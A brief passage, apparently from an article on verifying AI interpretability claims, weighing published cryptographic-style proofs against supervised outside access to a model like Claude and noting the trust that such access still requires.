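South and colleagues released working software for such proofs in 2024, but no leading AI company seems to have published one for an interpretability result. For a model as large as Claude, supervised access would be a more practical check for now. It would also let outsiders question the experiment's design, although the public would have to trust the people the company let in.
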